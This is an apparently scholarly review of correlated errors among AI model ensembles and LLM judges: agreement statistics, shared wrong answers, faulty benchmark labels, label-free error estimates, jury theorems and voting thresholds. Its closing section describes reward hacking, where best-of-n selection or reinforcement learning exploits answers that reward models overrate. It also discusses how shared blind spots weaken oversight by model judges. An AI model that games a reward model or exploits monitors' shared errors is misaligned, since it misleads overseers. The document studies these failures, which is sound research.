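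Even human judges working independently make some of the same errors, because some items are hard for everyone. When Kohli drew ten human verdicts at random for each item, they were equivalent to four to six independent verdicts, depending on the dataset. Choosing language models from different developers made their errors only slightly more independent. Error correlations averaged 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

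A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt had an effective number of only 2.6, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge in it. Here the choice of model mattered more: the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

### Agreement compared with chance

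How often members give the same answer can be measured without labels, but when the members are accurate, it is weak evidence about their errors. Two independent members that are each right 95% of the time will both be right on about 90% of cases, so they agree at least that often. Suppose instead that two members are each right on 60% of questions with four options. Both are right on 45% of the questions and both are wrong on 25%, including 15% where they give the same wrong answer. They agree on only 60% of the questions, but they share far more errors than independent members would.

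*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for accuracy by subtracting the agreement expected from independent models. If the two accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, a version for single answers is

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{chance}}{1 - A_{chance}}, \qquad A_{chance} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

where A is the observed agreement. (The original measure uses the models' probabilities in place of single answers.) For the weaker pair, chance agreement is 41% and κ is 0.32. If the accurate pair agrees on 92% of questions, its chance agreement is 90.3% and κ is only 0.17.

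Another measure is how often two members give the same answer to questions they both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two public collections of results. In the first, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the second, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice, and every pair of models exceeded the chance level.

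A regression related these rates to the models' characteristics. In the larger collection, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also matched more often. In the collection of 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on about 74% of their joint errors, compared with 60% for two average models. An ensemble of the most accurate models therefore tends to have members whose remaining errors coincide. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so different company names are poor evidence that two models are separate.

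The chance level of 33% is correct only if models choose all the wrong options equally often, and they seldom do. If 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 15% to another and 5% to the third, two unrelated wrong answers match 66.5% of the time (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²). Tieman and Markou therefore estimate the chance level for each question from the wrong answers of all the other models in their study of 38. This is the right baseline for testing whether two models are unusually alike, but it should not be used to discount the risk to a user. When ensemble members choose the same wrong option, there is no disagreement to warn the user, no matter how many other models also choose it.

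In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) compared three models' answers to questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer in 64% to 74% of cases. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled answers between questions, which preserves how often each model gives each answer but breaks the link to the question. After shuffling, the answers matched in 26% to 27% of cases.

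*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that 87% of failing models chose the same wrong option, but it gives no baseline for that figure. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time, so the excess is large, but part of it probably comes from wrong options that would tempt almost any model.

Choosing models that write differently can somewhat reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by how poorly their responses to the same open-ended prompts compress together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

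### Forecasts that share an outcome

Forecasts need a different baseline. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after he removed questions whose outcomes had probably appeared in the models' training data. By the formula above, the three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and averaging them would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%.

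Spiro concludes that the models act as a single oracle with some noise. The correlation alone cannot support that, because both errors contain the same outcome. Take two forecasters who know nothing and pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events. If their forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and half of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the correlation between their errors is

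$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04} = 0.86$$

That is higher than the correlation between Spiro's models. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, so that the outcome is constant within each group.

Spiro's other results are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A crowd of human forecasters had about half the mean squared error of the best model on the same questions, so a large part of the models' error was avoidable. The error correlation leaves out the average overestimate, so anyone testing an ensemble of forecasters should report both.

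### When every member is wrong

Pairwise error correlations, even when measured exactly, do not show how often three or more members are all wrong. Suppose three members are each wrong on half of the cases and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so all pairwise correlations are zero. In one ensemble with these rates, either none or exactly two of the members are wrong on any case, the four possible patterns are equally common, and all three are never wrong together. In another with the same rates, either exactly one or all three are wrong, again with four equally common patterns, so all three are wrong together on a quarter of the cases.

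Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measures the share of questions, β, that every model gets wrong. A method that selects one of the models' answers, whether by a vote or by a program that picks a model for each question, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. In a test on 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. Such a method could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems, while the best single model was right on 83.6%. The estimate of β is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

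A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on only 2.1% of the problems. Its prediction was accurate for two models and became worse as Chen added more. This would happen if every model fails on the same few problems. Suppose these are 5% of problems, and each model has an independent 10% chance of error on each of the others. Two models are then both wrong on 5.95% of problems, three on 5.1%, and any larger number on very slightly more than 5%, because adding models doesn't reduce the shared failures.

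Question format also affects how often models are all wrong. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one is likely to guess the right letter, so a multiple-choice test can make an ensemble look safer than it would be when writing its own answers.

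For a warning system, β is a pessimistic measure, because models that are all wrong may still give different answers. In Kohli's panel, the models disagreed on 22 of the 51 all-wrong pairs. A user should count unanimous errors separately.

### Shared misconceptions and faulty answer keys

All these measurements count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label. If the label is wrong, every member that gives the right answer is counted as making the same mistake. Suppose two members truly err on 2% of questions, independently, and 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If both members answer those 30 questions correctly, each appears to err on about 5% of questions, and both appear to err together on about 3%. Their measured error correlation is about 0.6, although the true correlation is zero.

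The distortion grows as members improve. If 3% of labels are wrong, they can account for at most 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 60% of those of a model that scores 95%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on several popular benchmarks, including one of school mathematics problems, the share of faulty questions exceeded the error rates reported for leading models. On a benchmark of hard images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) attributes 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors to images flagged as mislabelled. Faulty labels could therefore explain part of the higher match rate that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models.

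In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) look for faulty labels by comparing strong and weak models. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones, even on a hard question, so a label is suspect if they match it less often. Land and Bikel fitted curves for both patterns to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, then ranked the questions by how much better the curve for a suspect label fitted. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled. Some faults came from automatic rules used to build the benchmark, others were inherited from older datasets, and some questions had no single best answer.

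The 95% may itself be affected by shared errors, since a language model classified labels as wrong using the outputs of several others. A misconception that becomes more common as models improve would produce the same pattern as a faulty label. Degtiarev and colleagues are more cautious about the 134 of their 1,500 image questions on which every readable answer was the same and contradicted the label. Because their models often share wrong answers, they treat these questions only as candidates for human review.

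Reviewing the ten hardest questions in the Colombian law benchmark leaves at most five as good evidence of a shared misconception or gap in knowledge. Two questions referred to a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one concerned a contested doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two of the remaining five had answers such as "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid in favour of a concrete option, a shared error of the kind the test is meant to find.

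Faulty labels can also hide shared errors, including when a language model supplies the labels. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. This overrated models less accurate than the grading model, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. A reviewer should therefore relabel a random sample of the cases where the members unanimously match the label, as well as those where they unanimously contradict it, without seeing the label or the members' answers.

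## Judging errors when the right answers are unknown

Counting joint errors requires labels, and users often have to decide how far to trust a model before they have any. A hospital with a new scanner may collect thousands of images before anyone confirms a diagnosis. Several methods estimate errors from the members' answers alone, but each relies on assumptions about how the members err.

### When disagreement equals error

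In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate datasets of the same size disagree about as often as each one errs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for networks trained on the same data with different seeds. They trained 100 networks on 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, changing only the starting weights. The networks misclassified 33.7% of the test photographs on average, and two of them disagreed on 30.7%. When the training data differed too, the average error was 33.6% and the disagreement was 34.8%.

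Two networks with an error rate of 33.7% could in principle disagree on anywhere from 0% to 67.4% of the photographs, depending on how many errors they share. Disagreement also rose and fell with the small changes in error caused by varying network width, batch size and other settings. Estimates of the error from a single pair of networks were off by about 11% of its value on average, and using four pairs reduced this to about 3%. Disagreement matched error less closely in a task with 100 categories, where networks with different starting weights erred on 68.1% of photographs and disagreed on 59.5%.

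The networks disagree more often than they err on many photographs and less often on many others, and the two groups roughly cancel. Nakkiran and Bansal had already used this to rule out the simple explanation that every network gets the easy photographs right and guesses at random on the hard ones. If that were so, disagreement would equal error on each photograph, since a random guess matches another guess as often as it matches the label.

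Jiang and colleagues prove that they cancel exactly if the ensemble is calibrated in the following sense. Take all the inputs to which a share q of the members gives a particular answer. That answer must be correct for a share q of those inputs. In a task with two answers, suppose a share q of the members says "cat". Two random members disagree with probability 2q(1−q). By calibration, a share q of these photographs do show cats, and a member errs on each of them with probability 1−q. The remaining 1−q show dogs, and a member errs on each of those with probability q. The average error is therefore

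$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

which is the same as the disagreement. The equality holds for every value of q, so it holds for all the inputs together.

For example, suppose 80% of the members call each of 100 photographs a cat, and 80 of the photographs show cats while 20 show dogs. An average member gets 16 of the cats and 16 of the dogs wrong, 32 in all, and two random members disagree on 32 photographs on average. The two rates are equal over the whole set but not for any single photograph, where the chance of an error is 20% for a cat and 80% for a dog, while the chance of disagreement is 32% for either. The rates were equal in the high-low game for the same reason, because the true threshold had the same distribution as the members' thresholds.

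The equality can hold even when errors are not independent. In a two-answer task, it holds when a second member shares exactly half of an average member's errors. In the example, two members are both wrong on 16 of the 100 photographs.

### How a blind spot breaks the equality

Suppose an ensemble classifies 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs. On 500 of them it behaves as in the example, and on the other 500 all members agree and are right. Both the error rate and the disagreement rate are 16%. Now suppose 100 of the unanimous answers are wrong, so the failure probability θ is 1 on those photographs. The error rate rises to 26%, but disagreement stays at 16%. The ensemble is no longer calibrated, because its unanimous answers are right only 80% of the time, but the members' answers look the same as before.

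Jiang and colleagues found large failures of this kind when they trained networks on one style of image and tested them on another. All the images showed the same seven kinds of object, and the networks in the table had first learned from ImageNet:

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | Photographs | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Cartoons | Artworks | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
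| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

A user who took disagreement as an estimate of error would expect the last networks to classify three in four sketches correctly, but they classified fewer than three in ten correctly. Their shared pretraining doesn't fully explain this gap, since networks trained from scratch on photographs misclassified 78.2% of the sketches and disagreed on 23.9%. The disagreement rates alone don't distinguish the second row of the table from the fourth.

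### Checking calibration takes labels

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement is at most the ensemble's calibration error, a measure of how far its vote shares are from the true frequencies. But measuring the calibration error on new data requires labels for those data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular, since anyone with the labels could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added the same caveat to their final version after reading a draft of Kirsch and Gal's note.

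Calibration measured on familiar data may not hold elsewhere. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on small photographs, starting with the test photographs on which the networks disagreed least and gradually adding those with more disagreement. The calibration error grew as they added these, even on familiar data, and it was larger overall on a collection that included photographs from another source. The guarantee is therefore weakest where disagreement is high. For the networks that went from photographs to cartoons, the calibration error was 1.07, which made the guarantee useless because two rates can never differ by more than 1.

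Kirsch and Gal also explain that the disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if its own vote shares were the true probabilities. In their example, a model gives class A a probability of 20% when A is correct 70% of the time. If the model samples its answers from its own probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of the time and wrong 62% of the time, but two such answers disagree only 32% of the time. This calculation needs just one model with probabilities, so the disagreement rate reflects all the uncertainty in the predictions, aleatoric as well as epistemic.

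They concede that calibration does not explain a regularity in the experiments. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off even as calibration got worse.

### Predicting accuracy on new data

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a related pattern to estimate networks' accuracy on new data without labels for that data. For many new datasets, a plot of networks' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on familiar data is close to a straight line. When it is, agreement between pairs of networks falls on nearly the same line, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) also describes. Suppose pairs that agree on 80% of familiar inputs agree on 56% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of familiar inputs agree on 68% of the new ones. By the same line, a network that is 85% accurate on familiar data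 should be 62% accurate on the new data.

This method improves on equating disagreement with error because it starts from a labelled measurement. The user can also check that the agreement rates lie on a line. However, *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim that the pattern is universal, and a new blind spot could break it while the agreement rates still lie on a line. If every network gives the same wrong answer to a tenth of the new inputs and follows the line on the rest, both plots are still straight and have the same slope, but accuracy lies 10 percentage points below agreement, so the estimate is 10 points too high.

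*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free estimators, including this one, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most ranked accuracy well when the shift was an artificial corruption of the images, but they generally failed on natural changes such as a new camera location or background. Earlier papers had tested mostly on artificial corruptions.

Another approach is to look for disagreement deliberately. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) trains a second model, called the critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is

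$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{familiar}} + (D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{familiar}})$$

where D is the disagreement between the model and its critic. If the model errs on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of those and 28% of the new ones, the error on the new data is at most 30%. The bound requires that disagreement with the true rule rises no more than disagreement with the critic does. That is plausible, since nobody chose the true rule to contradict the model, but without labels nobody can confirm it. A critic built on features that lack the relevant information might never find the true rule's objections.

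The critic can also be needlessly pessimistic. To counter this, *ODD* (2025) makes the critic agree with the model wherever the new data overlap with the familiar data. According to the same paper, estimators without such a critic often overestimate performance, especially when the shift is large.

### Consensus among language models

Agreement among language models' answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) sampled 50 answers at a time to hard science and competition mathematics questions, for a total of 265,000 answers. The share of answers that matched the majority had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.59 with whether the majority was right. This share was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, whose extra consistency did not come with extra accuracy. A smaller check found that models from different companies made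 the same confident errors more often than expected by chance.

Models can agree with one another more than competent people do. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read mathematics tutoring conversations and classified why the student was struggling. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement was 0.17 to 0.19 higher than that of two human raters before the raters settled their differences. But the models agreed less with the raters' final labels than with each other. Their majority vote scored 0.57 against those labels, no better than the best single model's 0.60.

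Gorbett and Jana checked one model's answers by measuring how low a probability a second model gave them. On three benchmarks, this detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. But it misses errors that both models share, because the second model does not give those wrong answers a low probability.

### Errors that a contradiction proves

Some conclusions need no assumption about how members err. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on everything, any score is still possible. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20. One of them is wrong on each of those 20, so they make at least 20 errors between them, and at least one model has no more than 90 correct answers. If the user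 requires 91 from each, at least one has failed. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), also by Corrada-Emmanuel, uses this logic to build alarms for models that grade other models. The alarms have no false positives, but they do not detect shared errors, because those produce no disagreement.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to prove some shared errors as well. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever claim is true. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs of claims on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of shared errors cannot be lower.

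In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. Suppose that in the other 90 pairs both accept only the true claim:

| Claims that both models accept | Pairs | Shared errors | Proved without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the false claim | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the true claim | 90 | 0 | 0 |

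The floor is 6%, and the true rate is 10%. The other 4 shared errors are consistent mistakes, in which each model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Someone without the labels cannot tell the last two rows apart, because in all 94 pairs both models accept the same claim and reject its opposite. Swapping which claim is true in any of these pairs would turn a correct agreement into a shared error, or the reverse, without changing any answers, so the number of shared errors could be anything from 6 to 100. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the unlabelled answers can narrow this range without an assumption about which claims are true.

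The curves fitted to the faulty garden thermometer would pass this check every time. At half past eleven they all predict a temperature above 19 degrees, so they classify "it is above 19 degrees" as true and "it is 19 degrees or below" as false. These answers are consistent, but both are wrong because the air is at 18 degrees.

### Fifteen models and five datasets

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 open-weight language models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: short factual statements, answers that reflect common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, conclusions that may or may not follow from a text, and the sentiment of film reviews. They could calculate the floor on all of these except the misconceptions, where pairing a right answer with a wrong one would have required the labels.

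They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to predict whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally.

For the text answers, the floor initially accounted for between 71% and 98% of the shared errors on each dataset. The share was this high because the models tended to say yes to everything, so they often accepted both claims of a pair. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the cutoff so that the models accepted as many claims as the probes did, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of these models' agreements were then on a false claim, while the floor was only 2% to 11%.

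The floor proved between 5% and 77% of the probes' shared errors. The lowest figure came from the questions about a passage, where 73% of the shared errors were consistent mistakes by both probes. This was partly because the probes had learned from both claims of each training pair. Probes that learned from only one claim contradicted themselves more, so the floor proved between 20% and 98% of their shared errors. Training a model to be consistent can therefore remove the evidence of shared errors without removing the errors, so a low floor does not by itself show that shared errors are rare.

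The probes made fewer shared errors than the text answers. Two probes both accepted 9.1% of the false claims, compared with 13.3% for two sets of text answers at the same acceptance rate. This was because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated (0.28 against 0.25). The two probes disagreed on only about two fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

### Pairing models from different families

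Users often choose a checking model from another family, hoping it will make different mistakes. With the simpler of the two kinds of probe, pairing across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

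The joint-error formula explains why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% of the time when the correlation is 0.26. If the less correlated models each accept 22% instead, the joint rate rises to 9.3%. About half of the shared errors in the study would have occurred even if the models' errors were independent, so lowering the correlation cannot remove them.

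Two of the five families contained a single, relatively weak model that could appear only in mixed pairs, which biased part of the comparison against those pairs. Without those two families, mixing families still lowered the correlation, but shared errors were unchanged with one kind of probe and about one percentage point lower with the other. Shared-error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether its members are related. The pair with the lowest correlation can be a poor choice. On the factual statements, it shared errors on 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because the least correlated models were also weaker.

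### Searching the agreements for errors

The floor gives a minimum number of shared errors but does not locate the consistent ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims that both probes accept. It ranked a random shared error above a random correct agreement 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, and about 65% of the time on datasets it had not seen.

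On familiar factual statements, reviewers who checked the top tenth of the ranking would find 78% of the shared errors. They would find only 38% if the detector had learned only from the other datasets. On the misconceptions, 40% of the claims flagged by the transferred detector were shared errors, barely more than the 36% expected in a random selection. For some pairs of models the ranking was worse than guessing, with a score as low as 0.11, so an untested detector could direct reviewers away from the errors.

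Examining two models together was also unnecessary, since a detector trained on the better single model's activations did just as well. A probe trained only to recognise true claims scored 0.90 on familiar data. Ranking by the less confident probe's confidence requires no labelled examples of shared errors, and it scored 0.77 with one kind of probe and 0.71 with the other. The probes still need labelled claims, so even this method requires more than the models' answers.

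These results come from fixed sets of claims, and errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another wrote. The floor also depends on well-formed pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error. Only the factual statements had strict logical opposites, and in practice someone would have to generate and check the opposites.

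### What answers alone cannot settle

In a two-answer task, if two members disagree on a share D of the inputs, their average error must satisfy

$$\frac{D}{2} \le \text{average error} \le 1 - \frac{D}{2}$$

Exactly one member is wrong in each disagreement, so the average error is at least half the disagreement rate. It is highest if the members are also wrong every time they agree. In the example with 1,000 photographs, a disagreement rate of 16% therefore allows any average error from 8% to 92%. Assuming calibration narrows this range to a single estimate of 16%, but the ensemble with the blind spot gives the same answers and has an error of 26%.

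Adding members or analyzing their answers in more elaborate ways cannot remove this ambiguity. The same answers can be consistent with two different sets of labels, and any calculation that uses only the answers must give the same result for both. That result can be right for both only if it is a range that includes both error rates. Disagreements and contradictions can prove that errors exist, but no pattern of answers can prove that there are none.

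An estimator that gives a single figure has to rule out some of the possible labels by assumption, and that assumption often rules out shared errors. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard way to infer accuracy from agreement, assumes that members err independently once the label is fixed, so it treats agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on shared errors. With text answers on the film reviews, the measured rate exceeded that limit for 51 of the 78 pairs of models.

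Labeling a few cases on which the members agree can reveal shared errors that comparing their answers cannot. In the ensemble with the blind spot, a fifth of the unanimous answers are wrong, so a person who checks 20 of them at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

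## Deciding what to do when members agree or disagree

For most cases, the user has no label to check the members' answer against and has to accept the answer, review the case or stop. The more often members agree on wrong answers, the less weight their agreement deserves.

### What agreement is worth

Take three models that judge whether claims are true. Each accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. All three accept a claim that was equally likely to be true or false, so its odds began at 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

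$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{all accept} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{all accept} \mid \text{false})}$$

Consider three models that are each right 90% of the time, judging a claim that is as likely to be true as false. If they err independently, all three accept a true claim with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and a false one with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. The odds that a claim they all accept is true are therefore 729 to 1. If the models always answer alike, the second and third add no information, and the odds are 9 to 1.

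Suppose that 5% of false claims fool every model and that all other errors are independent. Each model must then accept about 5.3% of the remaining false claims to keep its overall rate at 10%. All three accept a false claim with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, which is barely more than 0.05. Dividing 0.729 by that gives odds of about 15 to 1 that a claim all three accept is true. The chance that it is false is about 6%, compared with 0.14% under independence.

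Adding models cannot remove this limit. Every model accepts the same 5% of false claims, so the denominator never falls below 0.05. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so the odds cannot exceed 20 to 1. Adding more models eventually lowers the odds, because each one might reject a true claim. If ten models all accept a claim, the odds that it is true are about 7 to 1, and if 29 do, it is slightly more likely to be false than true.

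Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in police line-ups. In their example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls because each further identification makes a biased line-up more likely. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned.

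Unanimity is usually less suspicious in an ensemble, because members tend to agree on easy inputs. If all the models accept the same 90% of true claims, the odds settle at 18 to 1, still within the limit of 20 to 1, and adding models does no harm. A user can estimate the real figure from labelled cases by counting how often all members accept a true claim and how often they all accept a false one. In Kohli's panel of nine language models, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, so the odds that a unanimous verdict was right were about 10 to 1.

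The starting odds also matter. If only one claim in ten is true, agreement among the three models with the shared 5% raises the odds to just 1.6 to 1.

### The jury theorem and dependent voters

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved two results about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. He assumed that each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and that members err independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. Hansen and Salamon treated neural-network ensembles as voters as early as 1990, according to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective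 Hallucination* (2026).

Secret votes may still not be independent in the sense that the proof needs, because two jurors who never speak can both believe the same lying witness. Similarly, ensemble members trained separately do not influence one another, but the same data shape all their answers. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's assumption requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the body of evidence. Extra jurors can help interpret that evidence, but even a perfect interpretation may lead to the wrong verdict.

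One possible repair is to assume independence only within a fixed set of circumstances. Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but in some circumstances the evidence is misleading and most jurors are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Exactly the same tension arises in ensembles, where members with unrelated seeds err independently on a given input x with probability θ(x), but θ(x) is above one half on some inputs.

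Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, prove a theorem that allows for members tending to be wrong on the same inputs, and conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The theorem requires that a member's chance of being right is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy then rises towards the share of inputs on which members are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be either. Suppose members are right with probability 80% on nine tenths of inputs and 20% on the rest. One member is right 74% of the time and a majority of three 82%, but no majority can exceed 90%, however large the group.

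If the condition fails, a larger ensemble can be less accurate. Suppose every member is always right on the same 60% of inputs and has a 40% chance of being right on each of the others. A single member is then right 76% of the time, while the majority vote of a very large ensemble is right only 60% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that members are equally able, and adding weaker ones can lower the majority's accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, and the paper concludes that improvement has to come from better models or from grounding their answers, not from consensus. Another assumption is that there is a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. This clearly holds for the temperature at midnight, but less clearly for which of two essays is better.

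When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than each wrong answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies this to repeated answers from one language model. As the number of sampled answers grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. On the other questions, more sampling makes the vote more likely to choose a wrong answer.

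Language models can also discuss a question before they vote. Discussion can make each model's answer more accurate by spreading information that only some of them had. But it also makes their answers less independent, so votes cast afterward are not separate confirmations. Whether discussion improves the result has to be tested.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a group of doctors might approach certainty if each one runs a new test on the patient and so adds new evidence. Even then, something about the patient's body could spoil all the tests. Another ensemble member trained on the same data is more like another doctor reading the same test result.

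### How many members should have to agree

A cautious user may accept a claim only if every model does. Shared errors make this less useful than it looks. The table compares two rules for the three models:

| Rule | True claims rejected | False claims accepted, independent errors | False claims accepted, 5% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two accept | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three accept | 27.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

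When members' errors are independent, the stricter rule removes nearly all false acceptances. When members share errors, it removes about one in eight, and it still rejects almost ten times as many true claims as the looser rule. If true and false claims are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile with independent errors when a false acceptance is more than nine times as harmful as a false rejection. With the shared errors, a false acceptance has to be more than about 32 times as harmful.

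*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies how to set a voting threshold, using votes from 28 language models on four tasks. Its statistical model allows the correlation between members' errors to differ between good and bad cases. The model can be used to choose a threshold based on how serious it is to accept a bad case or reject a good one, but fitting it requires labelled cases.

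### Inputs chosen to please the ensemble

An error rate measured on ordinary inputs can be far too low if something selects inputs for the answers they receive. Suppose that one essay in 1,000 contains a trick that makes every member of an ensemble give it top marks. A program that writes 1,000 random essays and submits the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of producing at least one with the trick, and will then probably submit it. Because the members agree on that essay, checking for disagreement won't flag it.

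Developers create this situation when they train language models with a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developer can then generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n, or use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring answers. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

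Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how far this can go when an ensemble's average score selects the best of K answers. If v is the variance of the average error and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the selected answer is at most

$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

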